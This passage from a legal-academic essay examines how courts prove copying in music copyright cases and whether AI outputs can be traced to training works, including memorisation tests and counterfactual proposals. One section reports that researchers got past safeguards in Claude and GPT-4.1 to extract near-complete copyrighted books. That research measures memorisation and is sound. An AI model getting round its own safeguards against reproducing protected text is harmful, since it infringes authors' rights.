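In *Williams v. Gaye*, Marvin Gaye's family argued that "Blurred Lines", a 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed "Got to Give It Up". The writers clearly knew the earlier song. Thicke had told interviewers that he wanted to make something with the same feel, though he later said under oath that he had exaggerated his part in writing "Blurred Lines". The family's expert identified similarities that included a vocal phrase, the hook, the bass line and the keyboard part. The writers replied that they had borrowed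 only the style of the period, which anyone may use. In 2015 the jury awarded about $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to about $5.3 million.

The Ninth Circuit upheld most of the judgment in 2018 by two votes to one, partly because the defendants had not made the procedural motion that would have let the court review the strength of the evidence. The dissenting judge thought the decision effectively gave the family ownership of a musical style. The interviews made it probable that Gaye's song had influenced the new one, but influence can be lawful. Evidence that the writers had the song in mind could not establish whether they had taken protected expression, which was the harder question.

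The Ninth Circuit long confused whether a defendant had copied a work with whether the defendant had unlawfully taken from it. According to Balganesh and Menell, a 1977 decision allowed strong evidence of access to reduce the similarity needed to prove both. This was a mistake because hearing a song fifty times makes copying more probable but does not increase the amount of protected music in the result. The court corrected the error in February 2018, in a case about a photograph. When it amended its *Blurred Lines* opinion that July, it removed every reference to the rule instead of explaining it.

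The Ninth Circuit abandoned the inverse ratio rule, which required less proof of similarity when there was strong proof of access, in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). A trustee for Randy Wolfe, of the band Spirit, claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". The bands had performed one after the other on a few occasions, and the guitarist Jimmy Page owned the album containing "Taurus", although he denied having heard the piece. Both works used broken chords and a descending chromatic line, which moves down by the smallest steps on a piano keyboard. The defendants said many earlier songs used the same devices. The jury found that Page and the singer Robert Plant had access to "Taurus", but that the works were not similar enough in their protected elements. A three-judge panel ordered a new trial, but a larger panel restored the verdict.

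The larger panel rejected the inverse ratio rule because the rule had caused confusion and favoured the owners of popular works, who can easily show access. The panel also reasoned that access meant less now that almost everything is online. A group of law professors led by Mark Lemley had argued that once access makes copying plausible, it should not strengthen the inference any further.

Balganesh and Menell reply that the court threw out a sound rule because its own earlier judges had misapplied it, and that it wrongly believed most other appeals courts had already rejected the rule. The odds calculation supports their logic. If further evidence of access did not matter once access was plausible, a defendant who might have heard a song once on the radio would be in the same position as one who had played it every day. The owner of a famous song has better odds because more songwriters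 have heard it, so the advantage comes from the evidence rather than from a legal privilege.

The court's concern about the internet is a reason to examine evidence of access more carefully. A song's availability among many millions online is weak evidence that a particular person heard it, so it should hardly change the prior odds. In *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), a case about photographs on Instagram, the Ninth Circuit held that posting a work online does not by itself show that the defendant probably saw it. That holding fits the reasoning behind the rule the same court had rejected.

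Balganesh and Menell prefer the method the English High Court used in *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), which concerned a phrase in Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You". Mr Justice Zacaroli examined the musical similarities, then the radio play and mutual friends through which Sheeran might have heard Sami Chokri's song, and then Sheeran's past conduct. He called the evidence of access "at best speculative" and reasoned that Sheeran's habit of crediting other writers made secret copying less likely. Weighing everything together without using numbers, he found that Sheeran had not copied. Because judges in England give reasons, other people can check each step, which they cannot do with a jury's verdict.

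### Common building blocks

More recent American cases have often ended without a judge having to decide whether anyone copied. In *Gray v. Hudson*, the rapper Marcus Gray, who performs as Flame, claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" took a repeating eight-note figure from his Christian rap song "Joyful Noise". His evidence of access depended largely on the song's popularity online and among Christian audiences. Buccafusco saw no reason to think that Perry or anyone who worked on her album had heard it. In 2019 a jury found for Gray and awarded about $2.8 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict the next year, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022, because the shared figure consisted of musical elements too commonplace for copyright to protect.

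The Second Circuit decided *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* in 2024. Structured Asset Sales, which owned a one-ninth share of the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On", had sued Sheeran over "Thinking Out Loud". Its case rested on a four-chord progression in which the second and fourth chords arrive slightly before the expected beat. The company accepted that neither the progression nor its timing was protectable alone, but argued that the combination was. The two songs' chords were not quite identical, and their melodies and lyrics were different.

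The older copyright statute that governed the 1973 song protected only the five pages of sheet music that its co-writer had sent to the Copyright Office. The court therefore excluded Gaye's recording, including a bass line that the company's expert said a musician would infer from the written chords. Sheeran's expert found the same combination of chords and timing in two earlier songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby". The company's expert replied that the best-known recordings of those songs lacked the combination, but the court considered this irrelevant. A defendant can prove that a feature is commonplace by showing that others had used it, and has to show that both composers could have heard an earlier work only when arguing that it was their common source.

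Even the trial judge found the case difficult and changed his mind about it. In 2022 he thought a jury should decide whether the combination was original. In May 2023, twelve days after a jury in a separate suit by other part-owners found that Sheeran had not infringed, he dismissed the company's claim. The appeals court affirmed in November 2024. CP24's *Supreme Court declines to hear copyright appeal* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court refused to take the case on 16 June 2025. The refusal leaves the decision in place but does not mean that the justices agreed with it. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Cement Ed Sheeran Copyright Win as Another Suit Looms* (2025) noted that another suit, which the company filed after registering a copyright in the recording, was still pending.

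Musical building blocks such as common chords are poor evidence of copying because many people use them, and copyright does not protect them even if the defendant did copy. Judges who dismiss a claim because the shared material is unprotected avoid the uncertain question of what the songwriter remembered. They can do this only when the material is clearly ordinary, and the juries in *Bolton* and *Gray* show how differently people judge that.

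Asay (2023) studied court rulings on similarity across copyright law and found that courts rarely relied on expert evidence, or even compared the works, when deciding whether copying had occurred. Claimants won much more often on that question than on whether the defendant had taken too much, partly because many defendants admit copying. But when copying is disputed, a court that does not compare the works has little basis for estimating how much more likely the similarities would be with copying than without it.

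### Does knowing about copying change what people hear?

Courts normally consider whether the defendant copied before they consider whether the works are substantially similar. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, point out that by then jurors have heard a great deal about the parties and about how and why each work was made. They ran two experiments to test whether this information affects judgments of similarity, which are supposed to depend on the works alone.

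In one experiment by Balganesh and colleagues, participants who were told that one work was a copy of another rated the two as more similar than participants who weren't told. In a second experiment, participants who also learned how much creative effort had gone into the protected work gave higher similarity ratings. The works had not changed, so Balganesh and colleagues conclude that the extra information distorts judgments of similarity.

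The experiments did not reproduce a trial, in which jurors deliberate together and lawyers on both sides can challenge the evidence. Participants were also told that copying had occurred, while a jury in a contested case has to infer it. The effect seems most likely to matter in cases like *Blurred Lines*, where jurors hear the defendant name the earlier song as a model. They may then hear the songs as more alike and decide that the defendant took too much, although the admission doesn't show how much of what was taken was protected.

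Jurors may also count the same evidence twice, if they infer copying from similarity and that belief then makes the works seem more similar. A juror who starts from even odds and gives the similarity a likelihood ratio of 2 reaches a 67% probability of copying. If that belief makes the similarity seem stronger, and the juror raises the ratio to 5, the probability rises to 83% without any new evidence. The experiments do not measure this effect, but they suggest it could happen. A court could reduce the risk by having the jury decide whether the works are substantially similar before it hears evidence about how the defendant made the later one.

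### Should courts stop asking about copying?

Buccafusco thinks these problems cannot be repaired. People create by recalling and recombining what they have experienced, so he argues that there is no clear psychological difference between creating and copying. He imagines three earlier works, each with five features, which letters represent:

| Work | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | A, B, D, F, G |
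| 3 | A, C, D, E, F |
| 4 (the new work) | A, B, D, E, F |

The new work shares four features with each of the others. To establish its source, a court would have to know which earlier works its author had stored in memory, how those memories had changed, and which ones the author had recalled while composing. Psychologists cannot answer these questions, and often the author cannot either. The likelihood ratio can also be low, because if the author knew Works 2 and 3, a close resemblance to Work 1 is unsurprising even if the author never encountered it.

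Buccafusco therefore proposes that copyright law drop independent creation. An author would get a copyright in whatever differs creatively from earlier works, whether or not the author had copied them. A later work would infringe if it was substantially similar in those protected respects and its use was not fair. Because courts would consider only similarity and difference, the rule would be output-based for human authors as well as machines. It would hold the developer liable in Case A, where a music generator produces a song that was never in its training data.

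Buccafusco's claim that independent creation cannot be known is too strong for many cases. Sometimes a defendant admits using the earlier work, a shared mistake reveals the copying, or a dated draft proves that the supposed copy was written first. Buccafusco accepts that Shakespeare did not copy Bob Dylan but considers such examples trivial. In less obvious cases, courts have to decide what probably happened, as they do about people's intentions in other areas of law. Evidence that a songwriter played a record every day should raise a court's estimate of the chance that she copied it, even if nobody can read her memory. Buccafusco is more convincing when he argues that these estimates are unreliable and that claimants and defendants are treated unequally.

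In principle, Buccafusco's rule would often protect songwriters who use common building blocks better than current law does. In *Fred Fisher*, the defendant pointed to earlier music with a similar ostinato, but Hand dismissed this because there was no evidence that the composer of "Dardanella" had taken it from that music. Under Buccafusco's rule, the earlier music would limit the copyright whether or not the composer had heard it. He uses the same reasoning to defend Taylor Swift, whose accusers claimed a phrase about players and haters that other songwriters had already used.

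The protection is incomplete because a combination can be new even if all its parts are old. In the table, no earlier work has all five features of Work 4, so its author might claim the combination. Another songwriter who combined the same ordinary features by chance would then have no defence, unless the court considered the combination too obvious to protect. Defendants would also need to find the earlier songs, and a poorer musician may not be able to pay an expert to search for them.

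True coincidence is the more serious difficulty, and Buccafusco concedes that an honest poet who recreated Keats's ode would become liable. He thinks such people are rare and would usually lose anyway, because claimants can now prove access easily. But the number of possible coincidences seems to be growing. He cites a report that people add 100,000 songs to Spotify every day, or about 36 million a year. If, for illustration, any two songs had a one in 100 million chance of being substantially similar by accident, a new song would have about a 30% chance of matching at least one song from the past year. At present, the owner of the matching song must also show that the writer probably heard it, but under Buccafusco's rule the two recordings would be enough evidence.

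Buccafusco mentions a rapper who sued Childish Gambino over a song with 335 views on YouTube. Gambino had almost certainly never heard it, which is a strong reason to reject the claim, but the proposed rule would make that irrelevant. Under the rule, the Bee Gees would also have had to rely on differences between the songs. Buccafusco replies that a second, independent copy of an existing work adds nothing to culture. That is plausible for an identical poem, but much less so for a song that resembles another in its chorus and differs elsewhere. He himself says that "My Sweet Lord" is valuable because people like how it differs from "He's So Fine".

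He also considers less drastic changes. Courts could presume that a defendant who had registered a song created it independently, as they already presume for claimants. Or they could let defendants attack a claimant's originality with evidence of access and similarity, the same kind of evidence claimants now use to prove copying. Either change would correct the imbalance in *Bolton* while preserving a defence for coincidence.

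Dropping the requirement to prove copying would matter least for famous songs, because almost everyone has heard them and access is seldom in dispute. *GEMA v. Suno*, a German case over AI-generated music, concerns well-known hits. The change would matter most for obscure songs, whose owners now have the most trouble proving copying and whose resemblance to a later hit is most likely to be accidental.

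## Can anyone show that an AI output came from a particular training work?

It is sometimes possible to show that an output came from a particular work. When a language model writes out several pages of a novel word for word, it must have learned them from some copy of the novel. It is much harder to prove the source of a melody, a character or a short phrase, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

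### Access to almost everything

A developer can search its training files for the claimant's work, whereas a songwriter cannot list every song she has heard. If the work is there, the model had access to it. If the files contain neither the work nor anything derived from it, the resemblance must come from coincidence, the user's prompt, or something the product looked up while answering. Such a search could settle Case A, in which a music generator produces a song close to one outside its training data, more firmly than testimony could settle what George Harrison remembered.

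Outsiders can rarely run this search, because companies that sell access to their models seldom publish their training data. The contents sometimes become known anyway. Meta is known to have trained its Llama models on Books3, a collection of about 200,000 pirated e-books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) notes that Llama's training data included *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta.

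Even when access is certain, it is weak evidence that a particular output copied a particular work. The songwriter who had heard 5,000 songs, and copied one of them in a tenth of her compositions, had a 1 in 50,000 chance of copying any given song in any given composition. Suppose a model has trained on 50 million works and copies one of them in a tenth of its outputs. If all the works are equally likely sources, the chance that a particular output copies a particular work is 1 in 500 million. The chance is higher for a famous book, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their data. For most works, though, nearly all the proof has to come from the similarity between the work and the output.

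AI may also make coincidental similarity more common. *Independent Creation in a World of AI* (Asay, 2020), written before the current systems existed, explained that the independent creation defence had rarely mattered. Two people hardly ever write the same book, and when two works do overlap, they usually share ideas or stock elements that copyright does not protect. But people who apply similar AI techniques to similar material may well produce similar results without copying each other.

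Asay welcomed this. Some scholars feared that if AI outputs could be copyrighted, one firm could generate millions of works and block anyone who later wrote something similar. With the defence, each author could own a version without infringing the other's. AI tools could also help authors find something less similar. Asay accepted that the defence does not help someone who wants to reuse a specific AI output, who would have to rely on fair use.

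The argument works best when neither person's output derives from a third work. Two AI systems trained on much the same websites, however, may produce the same tune after learning it from the same song. Their users did not copy each other, but both tunes may derive from that song. The appeals court in the Bee Gees case worried about such a common source, and overlapping training data make one more likely.

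### How researchers measure memorisation

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights hold that data in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the data by prompting it. Nobody can yet identify a book by inspecting the weights, so researchers usually look for memorisation by attempting extraction.

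The standard test uses a passage of 100 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). A match this long is convincing evidence of memorisation because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. Even if the model gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). Ordinary prose could continue in many ways at almost every word, so a passage the model has not memorised normally has a far smaller probability.

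Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran a version of this test on 200 books from Books3 and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose half the books at random. The other half included books by authors suing Meta and both popular and obscure titles. They took overlapping passages starting every ten characters in each book, roughly 27,000 for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated the probability that the model would complete each one exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

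Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The table gives the share of each book's text in passages above each of three higher probability thresholds. "Harry Potter" here means the first book in the series. Pythia is another family of openly released models trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
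|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Averages are misleading in court because a copyright claim is about a specific work, and only how much of that work the model memorised matters. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. A defendant might quote the 0.6% as proof that memorisation is rare.

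The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated a near-exact copy of the whole book, about 300 pages. Lemley and Cooper put the match at 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or American spelling. From the first sentence of *1984*, the model produced hundreds of pages almost word for word. With *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different story but named characters that the prompt had not mentioned.

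Kadrey can therefore show that the model trained on the novel but not, by this method, that it kept the text. The failure does not prove that the text is absent either, because a different prompt might have worked, and a model can keep text that no known prompt makes it reproduce.

### Books recovered from commercial models

Commercial products are harder to test because outsiders cannot see the model's weights or, usually, its output probabilities, and because developers add safeguards against reproducing books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial products in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. Their best runs recovered the following amounts of the first *Harry Potter* book.

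| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them by risk. The figures come from the most successful runs, on books chosen mostly because Llama had memorised them. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the US. Across the eleven books still in copyright, most runs recovered 10% or less.

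Ahmed and colleagues did not know what the four companies had trained on, so they inferred it from the models' outputs. If a model produces thousands of words of a novel after seeing one or two sentences, the novel, or a large part of it, must have been in the training data. The researchers tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing. They also failed to extract *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3. The companies may never have used the book, or the models may have trained on it without memorising it.

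So a claimant can sometimes prove access and copying without the developer's help, while a songwriter suing another songwriter can seldom prove them without the defendant's help. But this mainly helps owners of works that a model has memorised at length, which in these experiments were mostly famous books. Owners of obscure works are the least likely to benefit, and they also have the most trouble proving that a human songwriter had access to their work.

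Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Cooper co-wrote both book studies and the research on unseen text described below. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, in copyright cases, although he had no clients as of July 2026. The researchers' findings do not consistently favour developers or authors, and they have published the code for the study of open models.

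### Short matches and prompts that contain the answer

A capable model sometimes produces an existing sentence that it has never seen, just because the sentence is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens by comparing text from a model's training data with similar text from outside it. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the others.

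In the terms used for the music cases, a 10-token match has a likelihood ratio of about 4, because it is about four times as likely if the model trained on the passage as if it didn't. That would raise a 50% probability to about 80%, but it would raise odds of 1 in 500 million only to about 1 in 125 million.

The researchers turn the comparison into a formal test. They score the disputed passage by how easily the model generates it, then score N comparable passages that the model cannot have seen. The resulting p-value is

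p = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

If 4 out of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the disputed one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A passage the model had never seen would get a p-value this low at most 0.5% of the time. This holds only if the unseen passages are comparable to the disputed one, since a technical manual is a poor control for a love story. A claimant who tests thousands of passages should expect a few to get p-values this low by chance.

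The test also deals with prompts that contain the answer. A chatbot told to repeat a line from a book will do so whether or not the book was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo repeated passages from inside and outside its training data at equal rates, so the repetition was not evidence of memorisation. A published search method can find a prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues showed that the same method also makes the model produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after it was trained.

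These mistakes could now affect lawsuits. Cooper wrote the *Whack-a-Mole* note because actual and prospective claimants had asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from models fine-tuned for the study. The paper gave each model a summary of a passage, asked it to write the passage in the author's style, and repeated this 100 times. It then pooled every sequence of five or more words that matched any part of the book.

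Cooper objects that a run such as "two cups on the table" can occur by chance, and that a good summary supplies names, events and an order that a model can use to rebuild a sentence. The paper removed runs of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can still take separate words from the summary and join them. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had memorised 20–51% of the book but found no continuous run of more than 20 words. It did not test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score goes without memorisation.

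The pooled score is therefore weak evidence of copying, but the paper's long continuous passages, the longest about 460 words, are strong evidence. Cooper thinks it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of hidden memorisation, but objects to the paper's method of measuring it.

Comparisons with unseen text can also reveal memorisation that no user would ever encounter. Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10^-27 to 10^-21 for a 50-token continuation of a book passage could be too high to explain unless Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it. Such memorisation matters if a claimant argues that the model itself is an infringing copy, whatever it outputs. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to accept that argument only where extracting the work is straightforward.

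All these measurements concern verbatim or near-verbatim text. Copyright also protects a detailed plot, a character or a recognisable melody, and a model can reproduce any of these without repeating 37 words in a row.

### Would the model have produced it without the work?

Some computer scientists and economists have replaced the question "did it copy?" with a counterfactual one, which asks what the model would have done if it had never seen the work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, gave an early mathematical version called near access-freeness. Their definition compares the real model p, for each protected work c, with a safe model trained without c. The real model is near access-free with parameter k if, for every work c, prompt x and output y,

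p(y given x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y given x).

If k is 10, the real model can be at most 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as the safe model to produce any output. If the safe model would produce something close to the protected work with probability 2^-100, the real model would do so with probability at most 2^-90, or about 1 in 10^27. The bound is useless for short or common expressions because the limit can exceed 1. For example, if the safe model has a 1 in 500 chance of writing a phrase, multiplying by 1,024 gives more than 1.

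A developer can avoid training a separate safe model for every work by splitting the data in half, with each work in only one half, and training one model on each half. So for any work, at least one model was trained without it. The developer then combines the models by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities and scaling the results up so that they add to 100%. In this invented example, only Model 1 was trained on the protected passage.

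| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller probability | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected passage | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary continuation A | 5% | 50% | 5% | 49.95% |
| Ordinary continuation B | 5% | 49.99% | 5% | 49.95% |

The combined model produces the protected passage about 0.1% of the time, compared with 90% for Model 1. The combined model's rate is about ten times Model 2's, so k for this prompt is about 3.3.

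In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proved that this protection can fail completely. Suppose Model 1 always answers this prompt with the protected passage, giving probabilities of 100%, 0% and 0%. The smaller probabilities are then 0.01%, 0% and 0%, and after scaling the passage has a probability of 100%. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but k for this prompt has risen to about 13.3, which permits a 10,000-fold increase. Cohen showed that a prompt can cause this failure even if it contains only the work's unprotected ideas, such as a short description of its plot.

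Setting one small k for all prompts does not solve the problem, because a user can ask many questions. Suppose a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, while the real model gives heads 55% of the time for each 1 in a book's digital file and 45% of the time for each 0. No answer is more than 1.1 times as likely as under the safe model, so k is only about 0.14. Yet a user who asks about each bit enough times can reconstruct the whole book. Nobody would build a language model like this, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. These examples show that meeting the definition does not prove that a model can't copy.

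The definition also fits copyright law badly. Cohen agrees with Lee and colleagues that people who copied a work are not excused because they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. If the work was in the training data, the model had access to it. A low k can make a similar output less likely, but if one appears, it is still not an independent creation.

### Clean rooms and golden data

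Cohen's alternative borrows the idea of a clean room from reverse engineering. In a clean room, a team that has never seen a rival's product designs a compatible one from a description of what it does, so any similarities come from independent work. Cohen imagines a clean room containing a user and a model trained without the disputed work or anything derived from it, such as a parody or a translation.

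A user is "blameless" if, in every such clean room, their chance of producing something substantially similar to the missing work is at most β, a very small number. Training gives clean-room protection if every blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most κ. This covers users who ask many questions, because it compares their final output instead of a single answer. It does not protect a user who pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it, because that user would copy in the clean room too.

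Cohen proved that a developer can achieve this by combining two precautions. One is differential privacy, a property of a training procedure under which adding or removing any one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance that can be set to zero. The other is a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset could include the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both. If the data draw on N copyrighted works, the chance of copying is at most

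κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β.

Cohen guesses that a careful user could reach a β of one in a million or one in a billion. With the more optimistic figure, one in a billion, and an ε of 5 (so e^ε is about 148), the risk is at most about 0.15% for 10,000 copyrighted works and about 3% for 200,000. With one in a million, the formula gives a limit above 100% in both cases, so it guarantees nothing.

Golden data are the main practical obstacle, because a developer would have to recognise every quotation, adaptation and cover version, including those of works it does not own. Cohen thinks this is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for the data needed to train a large model from scratch. It might work for fine-tuning, but the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, not what the model had memorised earlier. Another obstacle is that nobody, including the user,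 can check whether a user is blameless.

Cohen's proposal for deciding who pays for copying is more usable. The provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and experts for each side would examine the data and testify. Courts routinely settle such factual disputes, and the user's state of mind would not matter. But the provider must have kept the data and must hand over all of it.

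### Dependence in a large collection

Liang and Lu would treat an output as infringing a work if the system could not have generated it without that work. Their test does not depend on how a system works internally, but a court would need a way to find out what a real system could have generated without the work.

Read literally, "could not have generated" would excuse almost any output, because a language model can give almost any sequence of words some tiny probability. A court would have to decide how much more likely the work made the output, which leads back to a ratio like the one in near access-freeness. The test also has trouble with near-duplicates. If the data also contain a foreign edition of a novel and long extracts from it on fan sites, removing the author's own file may change the model's output very little, even though repeated works are the ones models tend to memorise. A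 court would therefore have to remove everything that stems from the novel, as Cohen's clean room does.

Liang and Lu also prove that the test may become less restrictive as the collection grows. If highly unusual works are exponentially rare, the share of possible outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero, because the system can produce almost every output in several ways. If such works are more common than that, some dependence can last however large the collection gets. Their test would therefore give the most protection to works unlike anything else. The writer of a conventional thriller might have no claim even if the model had used the book, because other books would have served as well.

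### What a claimant would need

The most direct way to test whether a model would have produced an output without a particular work is to retrain it without that work, but this is rarely practical. BLOOM took three and a half months to train, and few claims would justify repeating that for one book or song. Training is also partly random, so one might have to retrain several times to distinguish the work's effect from chance. Other methods require less computation, but each answers a narrower question.

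| Method | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | Complete and honest records | Shows access, but not that an output used the work |
| Extract a long passage | The ability to prompt the model, and the original text | Works for near-verbatim text, and failure proves little |
| Compare with unseen text (Cooper and colleagues) | Similar text from outside the training data, and ideally the model's probabilities | Depends on how well the texts match |
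| Near access-freeness | Models trained without the work, such as two models on separate halves of the data | Can hold even when the model copies |
| Clean-room protection (Cohen) | Differential privacy and golden data | Too demanding for large training datasets |
| Counterfactual dependence (Liang and Lu) | Retraining without the work, or a reliable way to predict the result | Too expensive to repeat for each claim |

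Instead of retraining a model without a particular work, researchers can sometimes compare it with a model that another company has already trained. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates that Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorised. Phi 4 could complete only four small parts of the book, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which it had presumably learned from other sources. This supports the conclusion that Llama memorised the rest from its training data. The comparison is less conclusive than retraining Llama without the book, because the two models also differ in size, design and other training data.

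The developer is best placed to use almost every method in the table because it has the training data, the model's probabilities and the computing power. It could also record what it used before anyone sues. A claimant without those records can prove copying only if the output is long enough, and close enough to the work, to rule out coincidence. This is one reason some writers would let courts presume copying based on training records.

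### Training on other models' output

Training data now include text and images that other AI systems produced. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, for example, and outputs that people post online may enter the next scraped dataset without a label. Suppose Model A has memorised a chapter of a novel and writes it out for a user, who posts it on a website. Model B's developer then collects the page. B's records would list a web page or "synthetic data" but not the novel, and a search for the novel's title might find nothing.

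B still had access under Cohen's definition, because the page stems from the novel. Copying from a copy also counts as copying in ordinary copyright law. It is harder to prove, because the claimant may need both developers' records and a way to tell which of A's outputs reached B. If B reproduces a long passage of the chapter, the text shows that B learned it from something derived from the novel, whatever the route. There may be no distinctive wording to trace if B has picked up only a plot or a melody.

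A weakness of Liang and Lu's test is that an infringing output can become lawful once it is added to the training data. In the toy example of works at 0, 3, 7 and 10 on a line, an output at 8.5 infringes because the system could not reach it without the work at 10. If the developer adds that output to the training data, the system can reach 8.5 without the work at 10, and everything from 7 to 8.5 becomes permissible. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the collection always enlarges the set of permissible outputs. A developer could exploit this by training on its own infringing outputs. To prevent that, the court would also have to remove everything derived from the original work, which again requires a record of where each item came from.

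## What have courts decided about AI training and AI outputs under copyright law?

Developers sued for copyright infringement often admit that they copied works to train a model, so courts have focused more on whether the law excuses the copying than on whether it happened. They have also had to decide whether to judge the copying for training, the finished model, or the output.

### Fair use and the European exception

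In the United States, the main defence is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not merely replace the original. Fair use is an affirmative defence, unlike independent creation, so the defendant bears the burden of persuasion.

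EU law has no general fair use exception. Article 4 of a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and correlations. Copyright owners can opt out, but for online works they must do so in a form that software can read. A separate exception for research organisations has no opt-out. Under the three-step test, both exceptions may apply only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm its owner's interests.

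American and European copyright law give outputs different weight. When considering the market for a novel, an American judge can look at how people use the finished model, whereas a European judge starts with the purpose of the training copies and whether the copyright owner opted out.

Courts in Hamburg applied the European approach to LAION, the non-profit whose datasets were used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION's software had downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke to check that it matched its caption. A regional court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under the research exception, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025, both without needing to consider what any model had later done with the photograph.

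### Unlawful training, lawful outputs

The dispute between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence comes closest to Case C, in which a developer trains on material unlawfully and the system never reproduces it. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that attaches headnotes to court opinions. Each headnote states one legal point and links to the passage it summarises. ROSS, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million public-domain court opinions. The search engine wrote no text of its own and never showed users a headnote.

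To train its system, ROSS hired a firm called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes, so ROSS's system was learning from the judgment of Westlaw's editors.

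Copying was easier to prove than in the music cases. A headnote and a memo question could resemble each other because both paraphrase the same opinion, the common-source problem that worried the court in the Bee Gees case. But ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched memo questions that differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared all three texts and found 2,243 headnotes for which no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Bibas had declined to decide fair use in 2023, but he changed his mind in Bibas (2025), *Memorandum Opinion*, and ruled for Thomson Reuters.

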